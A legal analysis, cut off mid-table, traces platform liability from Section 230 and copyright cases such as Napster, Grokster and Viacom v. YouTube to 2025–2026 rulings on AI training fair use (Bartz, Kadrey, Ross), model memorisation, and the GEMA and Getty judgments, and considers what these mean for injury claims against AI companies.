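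Most of the money has come from settlements. A small Kentucky school district, chosen as a test case from about 1,200, settled in May for $27 million (OpenClassActions, *Schools' $27M Social Media Settlement*, 2026). In August, during the second week of trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta must also allow in an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about its safety features (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers with depression and eating disorders, ended during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, reached a deal. *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) does not give the amount.

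Shortly before Meta settled with the states, the Ninth Circuit rejected its attempt to appeal immediately on Section 230. Meta had argued that the statute gave it a right not to face trial. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment before appealing. A company that would eventually win may now have to pay for years of discovery first. EFF predicted that smaller services would respond by removing lawful speech whenever someone threatened to sue, which is close to what Wilkinson had feared in *Zeran*.

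State courts have ruled similarly. The highest court in Massachusetts held in April that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims over Instagram, because the alleged harm came from Instagram's design, not from users' posts, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). Nevada's supreme court also ruled against Meta that month. Meta (2026) asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision, arguing that lower courts are split on both Section 230 and the First Amendment.

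Claims about content still fail. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), plaintiffs who blamed Facebook for contributing to violence in Myanmar asked the Ninth Circuit to apply Myanmar's law instead of Section 230. The court refused and applied Section 230 to their claims.

### Napster, Grokster and YouTube

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so copyright owners never had to overcome it. Their cases depended on what the company knew and intended.

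Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers. It stored no music, but its servers kept an index of who had which song. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit accepted that, under the Betamax rule, it could not infer knowledge of infringement merely from how the system worked. But the record industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Following *Netcom*, the court held that an operator that learns of specific infringing material and fails to remove it is a contributory infringer. Napster was also vicariously liable, since it could block users and its future income depended on attracting more of them. Napster then built a filter that it said worked 99.4% of the time. The trial judge would not let it reopen until the filter worked completely, and the free service never reopened.

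AOL had received specific complaints too, but under Section 230 it owed Zeran nothing.

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that needed no central index, so unlike Napster, they had no list of files to check. Lower courts ruled in their favour under the Betamax rule, even though the film studios' expert estimated that nearly 90% of the files available were copyrighted. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), holding that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the device also has lawful uses.

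Justice David Souter found three kinds of evidence that Grokster and StreamCast intended to promote infringement. Both companies tried to attract Napster's former users, and StreamCast designed advertisements for that purpose. Neither tried to develop a filter. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used their software more, and most of that use was infringing. Souter added that neither the missing filter nor the advertising income would have been enough alone, and that basing liability only on a missing filter would leave the Betamax rule with little meaning. Grokster closed that November and agreed to a $50 million judgment.

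YouTube hosted videos for its users, so it could rely on the DMCA safe harbour, a defence that Grokster lacked. Viacom, which owned MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in 2007 for $1 billion over tens of thousands of clips. YouTube removed material when notified, so Viacom had to show that YouTube had known of infringement before any notice arrived. YouTube's own employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material.

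In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that a host does not lose its safe harbour just because it is generally aware of infringement on its site. The host must know about specific infringing clips, or know facts that would make specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person, because otherwise it could not know what to remove. But a host cannot deliberately avoid learning about particular clips. The court sent the case back to the trial court partly because a founder's internal report had listed well-known shows available on the site. YouTube won there again in 2013, and the parties settled in 2014.

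### What companies did under each regime

The DMCA gives a host a strong reason to remove whatever a copyright owner complains about and little reason to check whether the complaint is valid. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests by hand. The sample came from more than 108 million requests made over six months in 2013, most of them sent to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would be about 4.5 million mistaken requests across the whole set. Nearly 30% raised some question about their validity, such as a possible fair use, but a questionable request can still be correct, so the 4.2% figure is safer to rely on. Requests sent to a small website may differ from those sent to a search engine.

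*The Multatuli Project* (2004), by Sjoera Nas of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes a small Dutch experiment that tested hosts rather than the senders of complaints. Nas posted an 1871 text with ten internet providers. Its author had died in 1887, so the copyright had expired. Nas then complained to each provider in the name of an invented society that claimed the copyright, and seven removed the text. The European rules they operated under also made a host's protection depend on removing unlawful material once it knew about it.

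YouTube went beyond what the DMCA required and built Content ID, which compares uploads with works that copyright owners have supplied. YouTube's first copyright transparency report counted 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won 60% of the disputes, which means more than two million claims were wrong. The true number could be higher, because some users don't know that they can object or are afraid to.

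There are no comparable figures for Section 230 because the statute does not require anyone to send a notice or any host to act on one. For *The New Governors* (2018), Kate Klonick interviewed people who had worked on moderation at the large platforms. The platforms had written detailed rules and hired many reviewers without any legal duty to do so, partly because users leave a site they find unpleasant. Large companies moderated even with immunity, but immunity also protected sites that made money from gossip and humiliation.

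In 2018, Congress removed Section 230's protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within two days of the final vote, before the bill became law. The law also created a new criminal offence, which federal prosecutors had used once by 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office. Craigslist's reaction suggests that a company may drop a whole service, including its lawful uses, if it can't easily tell which users create the risk.

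### Whether copyright doctrine crossed over

In these decades, judges borrowed mainly from other areas of law for use in copyright. Justice Souter adapted the inducement rule in *Grokster* from patent law and said that it also reflected the common law. To explain when a search engine contributes to infringement, the Ninth Circuit in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007) used the tort principle that people intend the natural consequences of their actions.

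There are few examples in the other direction, and none of them changed who won. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), college athletes sued the companies that hosted websites selling secret films of them undressing. Judge Frank Easterbrook noted that copyright and patent law make a seller liable for a product with little or no lawful use, and that web hosting has many lawful uses. The comparison supported his conclusion that a host does not aid and abet its customers merely by serving them. Five years later, in a case that Craigslist won over discriminatory housing advertisements on its site, he cited *Grokster* as proof that Section 230 could not be a complete immunity for user content. The argument was weak because the statute's exception for intellectual property explains *Grokster* just as well.

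Other judges considered the copyright rule but declined to apply it. *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) concerned an email posted online that falsely accused a lawyer of owning art looted by the Nazis. The Ninth Circuit described the DMCA's system of notices and counter-notices with some approval, but noted that Congress had added nothing like it to Section 230.

Courts even reached opposite results on encouragement in the two fields. TheDirty.com invited readers to send in gossip, chose what to publish and added comments. A jury awarded $338,000 to a teacher defamed by its posts, but the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, reversed in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). It held that encouraging defamatory posts does not amount to materially contributing to what makes them defamatory. Under *Grokster*, a site that invited readers to send in pirated films would have faced a serious risk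 of liability.

Some people tried to use copyright law to remedy personal harm. A victim of "revenge porn" who took the picture herself owns the copyright in it and can send a DMCA notice, which for years was often the only quick legal way to get it removed. The Ninth Circuit limited this use of copyright in *Garcia v. Google* (2015). Cindy Lee Garcia was paid $500 to act in what she thought was an adventure film. The producer dubbed over her lines with an insult to the prophet Muhammad and posted the result on YouTube, and she received death threats. She claimed copyright in her five-second performance and asked for the video's removal. The court took the threats seriously but ruled against her because copyright protects an author's interest in a work, not a person's safety.

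Judges mostly kept the two fields apart because Congress had separated them in the text of Section 230. Courts have disagreed about intellectual property claims under state law. Goldman notes that courts in the Ninth Circuit apply Section 230 to these claims, while courts elsewhere mostly do not. Another reason for the separation may matter more for AI. A judge who dismisses a case under Section 230 never has to decide when a company is responsible for its users' wrongs, and so doesn't need copyright law's answer to that question. If Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes, judges will have to decide the question, so the lack of borrowing from copyright law before 2026 is poor evidence of what they will do.

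### How far early rulings locked in a regime

*Zeran* was the first appeals court decision on Section 230, and it was still the main one a quarter of a century later. Nearly every other federal court of appeals followed it, though Easterbrook's court expressed doubts. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube grew under the rule, so they had both a reason to defend it and the money to do so. Their growth also made judges wary of disrupting a large part of the economy. At the hearing in *Gonzalez*, Justice Elena Kagan said that she and her colleagues were not the nine greatest experts on the internet. Congress considered many bills but made only one substantial exception to Section 230, in 2018. For most of the more than 28 years between *Zeran* and the Los Angeles verdict, people with serious injuries had little chance of reaching a jury.

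However, courts did eventually narrow Section 230, without help from Congress. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), which supports the statute, criticizes courts for weakening it over the past three or four years. Plaintiffs' lawyers found a claim that courts had not considered in the early cases, and a $17 billion settlement followed within about five years of *Lemmon*.

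That reply is right about design but not about the kind of harm Zeran suffered. In a 2025 California case that Goldman describes, a website refused to remove posts accusing the plaintiffs of protecting scam artists, even though the user who wrote them had agreed to their removal. The court dismissed the claim under Section 230. Design claims also remain uncertain until appeals courts review the 2026 verdicts, and the settlements bind only the parties. On balance, the history supports a moderate version of the lock-in argument. An early ruling can delay a whole class of claims for decades, and a legal theory that gets around it may help only the plaintiffs whose injuries fit that theory.

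This is still only one history, and other early rulings would suggest a different lesson. Congress overturned *Stratton Oakmont* within nine months, and *Frena* lasted only until *Netcom* and the DMCA. *Zeran* survived because it interpreted a national statute in favour of an industry that was about to become very rich. We also can't know how the internet platforms would have developed without *Zeran*. They might have grown under a stricter American rule too, since the big ones also operated in Europe, where a host could be liable once it knew of unlawful material.

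The legal setting is also different for AI. Section 230 is a single federal statute, so one influential reading could spread across the country and override state law. Injury claims against AI companies, by contrast, rest mostly on the tort law of 50 states. If Ohio's highest court decides that a chatbot company owes its users no duty of care, a Texas court can still decide the opposite under Texas law.

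## 2025 and 2026: whether training on copyrighted works is fair use

Because copyright law is federal, a single appeals court ruling on AI training could have about as much reach as *Zeran*. The first important rulings came in June 2025, when two trial judges in the same federal district court in northern California decided cases against Anthropic and Meta within two days of each other. Both companies won on training, though for different reasons. In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against a much smaller company, Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

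### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, began collecting books in early 2021. One of its founders downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen) that June, and two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, a year later. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

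By 2024 Anthropic had become less keen on pirated books for legal reasons. It hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic added the scans to the pirated files in a central library that it meant to keep forever, and engineers picked books from it to train successive models.

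Three authors sued Anthropic, which argued that it had used their books for a single purpose, training. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup instead separated what Anthropic had done into several uses and required a justification for each. He decided the issue by summary judgment, without a trial, using facts that the parties did not dispute or that he assumed in the authors' favour.

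Alsup found the training use transformative, "spectacularly so". Anthropic had used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a model could answer new prompts with new writing. Alsup compared this to a person who reads widely and then writes. He reasoned that an author can charge for a book, but not for each time a reader remembers it. He considered copying whole books reasonable because a model needs billions of words. The authors warned of an explosion of competing books, and he replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect.

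Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one that was easier to store and search, and it had not shared the scans outside the company.

Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, and that all four factors counted against it. Each pirated copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. The company had also kept books it had decided never to use for training, so it could not defend the whole library as a step towards training. Alsup doubted that downloading a book from a pirate site could ever be justified when the book was on sale, but his ruling did not depend on this. He also said that his decision did not rest on Anthropic's bad faith, although bad faith could raise the damages by showing that the infringement was wilful.

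The training part of the ruling depends heavily on what users saw. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. (Whether a model that has memorised a book is itself a copy is a separate dispute.) But Anthropic used software to filter prompts and answers, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. If it had, Alsup wrote, they "would have a different case". *Bartz* is therefore much less helpful to a company whose filter lets infringing copies through than the word "spectacularly" suggests.

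### How the *Bartz* settlement reached $1.5 billion

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated library. At that point, statutory damages could not exceed $900,000, because Anthropic had pirated six books by the three authors and the maximum for wilful infringement was $150,000 a work.

In July 2025, Alsup certified a class, which allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners whose books Anthropic had taken from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. These claims were unusually easy to combine because Anthropic had downloaded each collection in bulk and its defence was the same for every book. It had also downloaded catalogues with titles, authors and ISBNs, which helped to identify the owners. Alsup left Books3 out of the class, as its records were poorer.

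The class covered only works with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. Those limits and the many duplicates reduced seven million files to about 482,000 works. Statutory damages would have been at least $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, and as much as $72 billion if a jury found wilful infringement and awarded the maximum. Anthropic's annual revenue was then somewhat more than $1 billion, according to the order.

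Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, but it settled in August, about three months before the trial date. It agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work before legal fees. The amount per work was four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. Alsup first withheld approval because he wanted more detail on how owners would make claims. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, which allowed owners to be notified before a final decision.

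According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement resolves only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain its models, and copyright owners can still sue over infringing outputs. The largest payment in AI copyright litigation up to then was therefore for how Anthropic obtained books. Under Alsup's order, it would have owed these authors nothing if it had bought and scanned every book from the start.

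### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Meta trained its Llama models on some of the same pirate collections. It had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers usually did not hold the necessary rights, some did not reply, and only one named a price. In spring 2023, after the question was escalated to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen books instead. Thirteen authors sued, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of their books.

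Most of the reasoning in Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), favours the side that lost. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, noting that people read novels for entertainment but use Llama to edit emails, translate or write code. But he considered the fourth factor, harm to the market, more important than the first, and he thought Alsup had brushed it aside. He argued that a teacher who uses books to train children does not create a product with which one person can generate countless competing books.

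He called this harm market dilution. A romance novel written by a model can substitute for one written by a person, even if it copies no protected expression. To Chhabria, news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels seemed vulnerable. He thought Agatha Christie's sales were probably safe, but that large numbers of machine-written mysteries might prevent the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He predicted that authors would often win such cases because of dilution, and that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most circumstances.

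These thirteen authors still lost, because they had hardly argued dilution. Their complaint did not mention it, and neither did their motion for judgment. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether they competed with these plaintiffs' books, and how many sales they took. Meta had offered expert evidence that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales, and the plaintiffs had no figures to rebut it.

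He also asked how much of the threat came from the copying. He wrote that the right comparison was with a world in which companies trained models only on material they were free to use. A model trained on books whose copyright had expired might also produce a flood of competing novels, so the authors would have to show that training on their own books made the flood worse.

Chhabria called the two arguments the plaintiffs did make "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce their work. Meta had trained its models not to recite copyrighted text, and neither side's expert could get them to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract it. The second was that Meta had deprived the plaintiffs of licence fees for training. Every fair use deprives the owner of a fee, so if that loss counted as market harm, the fourth factor would always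 favour the owner. Alsup had rejected the same argument.

The two judges also disagreed about the downloads. Chhabria accepted that downloading a book and training on it were different uses, but he considered the download in light of the training. He said that a researcher who downloaded pirated books to write an article about pirate libraries would almost certainly be making fair use of them. The source would matter more if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of that. The rulings conflict partly because the facts differed. Anthropic kept books it had no plans to train on, and the authors could not show that Meta had done the same. The rest is a real disagreement, and Chhabria cited Alsup's order as one he was departing from.

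The ruling for Meta bound only the thirteen authors who sued, because Chhabria had not certified a class. It also did not decide their claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto and shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of this lawsuit. Its search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. Nobody owns those opinions, but editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, add headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law, linked to the matching passage.

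To train its system, Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. In effect, the system was learning from how Westlaw's editors had matched points of law to passages.

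In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the issues for a jury. While preparing for the trial, he studied the materials again and decided that he "had not gone far enough", as he wrote in his 2025 opinion for the District of Delaware. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the matching memo questions and court opinions. He found that for 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He then ruled that this copying was not fair use.

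The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The headnotes were original enough for protection because editors had to choose which points to cover and how to word them.

Ross's best argument on fair use was that its customers never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court answered that training, as an intermediate step, "arguably" made a slight difference. But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also didn't need the headnotes, since it could have written its questions from the free opinions. It used headnotes because they were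 quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

Ross also stressed that it had taken only 2,243 of the 28 million headnotes on Westlaw, or about 0.008%. (Brinsa gives the share as 0.08%, which is ten times too high for 2,243 headnotes but would be roughly right for 25,000.) The court was not persuaded, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross had no need to copy any. On market harm, Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

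### What *Ross* means for generative AI

Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", since it returned existing passages instead of writing new ones. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's ruling on this ground in *Bartz*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers nevertheless expected litigants to test how far the reasoning extends almost immediately.

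While the appeal was pending, Thomson Reuters said that its dispute differed from others over AI training, according to Hughes (2025), in *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling under appeal threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution", according to the transcript released by the Third Circuit (2026). Ross's loss gave each side a reason to change its position, because a broad reading of the decision now favored copyright owners and a narrow one favored AI companies. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took the broad view for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. AI companies can answer by citing the court's description of Ross's system.

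Some critics think the decision was wrong even as applied to Ross. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. There may well be only a few ways to state a legal rule in one sentence. If so, Thomson Reuters should have lost on many headnotes before the court reached fair use.

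| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Trial court, California | Trial court, California | Appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania |
| Product | General-purpose chatbot | General-purpose models | Legal search engine competing with the owner |
| Was training transformative? | Yes, "spectacularly so" | Yes, highly | Barely |
| Competing works written by a model | Irrelevant | Potentially decisive, but no evidence | Not at issue |
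| Pirated copies | Need their own justification | Judged by the purpose of training | Not at issue |
| Result on training | Fair use | Fair use on this record | Not fair use |

All three rulings fit the rule that training is less likely to be fair use the closer the finished product comes to doing the same job as the copied material. Chhabria wrote in a footnote that a model designed to produce substitutes for its training material could be less transformative than a general-purpose one. A chatbot trained on medical textbooks and sold to medical students as a replacement for those books would have a weaker fair use defense than Claude or Llama. The hard case is a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, a few of which compete directly with works it was trained on. None of the three courts had to decide how to weigh those few uses against the rest.

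*Ross* binds trial courts only in the Third Circuit, while most of the large AI copyright cases are in California and New York. But a copyright owner can sue a company in the state where it is incorporated, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. Owners with a choice of court now have a good reason to sue in Delaware. The ruling may not be final, because the losing party has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, a period that runs until at least 28 December 2026.

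### Injury claims about training

Injury law has no fair use defence, so the reasoning about training helps an injured person only if some of it is useful without that defence. People who sue over a chatbot's advice usually blame the conversation, but they could also blame choices the company made before release. In a design defect claim, they might allege that the company trained the model on forums where people encourage one another to starve themselves, or rewarded it for agreeing with users. In a negligence claim, they might allege that the company selected or tested the data carelessly. If a company trained a medical system only on records of adults, a child's parents could allege failure to warn.

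The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* brought a negligence claim, which Chhabria dismissed early on. That claim concerned the use of their books, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how he would treat a claim by someone a chatbot had injured.

Claims about training matter most for models like Llama that anyone can download. Anthropic can put a filter between Claude and its users and improve the filter after an accident. Once a user runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer can't insist on a filter, so training is its main chance to make the model safe.

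The copyright cases have produced some useful facts for such claims. Alsup found that Anthropic's engineers could remove a book or a whole category of books from a training set, and that they tested how more, fewer or different books affected the model. A company that can do this will find it hard to argue that it couldn't control its training data. These findings do not prove that removing dangerous material would have kept dangerous information out of the model's outputs, because a model can often piece together the same information from harmless sources.

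### Examining each stage separately

Alsup examined each stage of development separately, an approach that looks easy to transfer to injury cases. A plaintiff's lawyer could look for carelessness in data selection, training, testing, release and monitoring, and a developer's care at one stage would not excuse carelessness at another.

However, the method can be enough to win a copyright case but not an injury case. Anthropic infringed copyright when it downloaded a pirated book, whatever happened to the book afterwards. A company that trains a model carelessly has not committed negligence until someone is hurt as a result. If the filters catch every dangerous answer, nobody has a claim over the training. In *Bartz*, too, a model that had supposedly memorised whole books caused no legal trouble over its outputs as long as the filter worked. An AI company in an injury case would therefore ask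 the court to judge the system as a whole, as Chhabria did with Meta's downloads.

Chhabria's comparison with a world without the copying may transfer better, though it mostly helps defendants. It closely resembles the ordinary test of causation in tort, which asks whether the injury would have happened anyway. Suppose a man poisons himself after a chatbot tells him which household chemicals to mix, and his family blames the company for training the model on a manual about poisons. They would have to show that a model trained without the manual would probably not have given the same answer. That could require training another model, or expensive expert evidence about how such a model would have answered. Showing that a filter would have blocked the answer is much easier, so most families will probably do better to argue that the safeguards were inadequate.

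### Judging training by the product's purpose

The Third Circuit refused to treat training as a technical step separate from the product. That approach would help an injured user who wants documents about training, because it connects development choices to what the company was trying to sell. If a company tuned a companion chatbot to keep teenagers talking as long as possible, that purpose would be highly relevant to whether the design was reasonable.

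But injury lawyers hardly need *Ross* for this, since product liability already depends partly on a product's intended use and foreseeable misuse. "Purpose" also means something different in copyright. Ross lost because its product did the same job as Westlaw, but a product can serve the same purpose as another and still be safe. The descriptions of generative models in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* may matter more, because a company that wins on fair use by saying its model creates new text will find it awkward to claim later that the text is someone else's and therefore covered by Section 230.

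The Third Circuit's remark about ease does not apply well to negligence, where the cost and trouble of a precaution count. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the negligence rule in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that removing all discussion of poisons from the training data would cost $3 million, including the harm to the model's usefulness for pharmacists and students, and would eliminate the risk of a death valued at $10 million. If the chance of that death were 10%, the expected loss would be $1 million and the company could reasonably leave the material in. If the chance were 50%, the expected loss would be $5 million and the company should take it out. Few juries calculate this explicitly, but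 many courts compare risks and benefits in a similar way when they judge a product's design.

### Penalising how a company got its data

In *Bartz*, the source of the books cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, but in most injury cases the source should make no difference. Many states treat breaking a safety statute as proof of carelessness, but only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. The Copyright Act exists to protect authors' incomes, so infringing it would not usually count as such proof. The source should not justify punitive damages either, because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that a court may not use them to punish a defendant for misconduct unlike the conduct that harmed the claimant.

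The exception is training data that is itself harmful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images for training image generators, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. A victim shown in one of those images could object to the copying as well as to anything the model later produced. Federal law provides a fixed sum of $150,000 for victims of certain child exploitation crimes who suffer injury as a result, the closest thing in injury law to copyright's statutory damages. The victim would still have to prove the underlying crime, and a company that downloaded billions of images automatically would say it did not know these were included.

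The burden of proof also works against injured people. Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic had to prove it. The company had withdrawn a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, and Alsup held the gaps in the record against Anthropic. In a negligence case the claimant bears the burden, so gaps in the training records will usually hurt the claimant. A judge can penalise a company for destroying evidence that it had a duty to keep, but not for failing to create detailed records.

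### Why a settlement like *Bartz* is harder to repeat

*Bartz* became expensive because one act of downloading gave the owners of hundreds of thousands of works nearly identical claims, each with statutory minimum damages. Injury claims have no statutory minimum, and they vary from person to person. Two people who harmed themselves after using the same chatbot will have had different conversations, medical histories and families, and a jury may find that the chatbot caused only one of the injuries.

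Those differences also make it hard to certify a class. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for possibly millions of people exposed to asbestos. They had encountered different products for different lengths of time, and some were dying while others were not yet ill. Everyone agreed that asbestos was dangerous, but there is no such agreement about any given chatbot. A court can still coordinate many separate injury suits and hold test trials, as in the social media litigation, but each claimant has to prove or settle their own case.

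If the average death claim settled for $5 million, an AI company would have to settle 300 of them to pay as much as Anthropic did. The tracker that Tone cites lists fewer than a third as many liability cases of all kinds. Large totals are more likely in suits that state governments bring under consumer law, like New Mexico's against Meta. These suits would probably concern what the company told the public about safety, and the training data it chose would matter mainly as evidence that those statements were false.

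## 2024 to 2026: who is responsible for a copied output, and whether the model is itself a copy

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if Claude had given anyone an infringing copy. Songwriters, newspapers and film studios are now bringing such cases. They have to show that an output copies their work, and that the company is responsible for it even though a user typed the prompt. Some also argue that the model itself is an unlawful copy, whatever users do with it.

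### Memorisation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its training determines how probable each possible next token is. Usually many continuations are plausible. But if a passage appears often in the training data, as the lyrics of a hit song do, each successive token may be so probable that the model reproduces the whole passage. Memorisation means that a model retains training material in a form that someone can extract.

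Plaintiffs usually prove that a model has memorised a text by getting the model to reproduce it. The New York Times attached 100 examples to its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, in which GPT-4 was given the opening of an article and continued with long passages nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results.

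Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can measure memorisation more directly by calculating the probability of a given continuation. In May 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passages of 50 tokens from various books and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. The probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

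That difference helps to explain why the experts in *Kadrey* could extract so little of the plaintiffs' books. Websites often quote Harry Potter but seldom quote most other novels. A court therefore has to decide separately for each work whether a model memorised it, because the answer for one book is weak evidence about another.

### Munich: the model contains the songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. They switched off web search in the custom chatbots they used so that the model could not look up the answers. ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word, then added a verse it had invented. OpenAI accepted that the lyrics of all nine songs were in its training data.

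The court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), defines a copy broadly, as any physical fixation of a work from which people can perceive it, directly or with the help of a machine. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that nobody could point to the place where a song was stored. The court thought this didn't matter. An MP3 file discards part of the sound, and a JPEG file can scatter the information about an image, but both can hold copies.

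EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a company makes while assembling training data. It held that the exception did not cover lyrics that remained in the finished model, because those copies no longer served any analysis.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had selected the training data and designed and operated the models, while GEMA's short questions had not specified any of the content. A user does not make the copy merely by entering a prompt that triggers it, though the court left room for an exception where the user provokes the output. OpenAI's example was a riddle with 13 small tasks, such as multiplying 6 by 6, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. GEMA's questions were nothing like that, but its lawyers had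 set up some of their custom chatbots as experts able to recite any song lyric in full, which was more help than an ordinary user would give.

### London: the model contains no photographs

One week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled for Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty had already given up most of its copyright case. During the trial it admitted having no evidence of training in the UK (Tobitt, 2025), and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* notes that it also abandoned its claims over outputs.

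Getty's remaining claim was for "secondary infringement", which in UK copyright law means dealing in infringing copies. This differs from secondary liability for someone else's wrong. A company infringes if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made its weights. According to Burges Salmon, Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs.

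Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that software could be an "article". But she held that an article cannot be an infringing copy unless it stores a copy, and that Stable Diffusion did not store one.

| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
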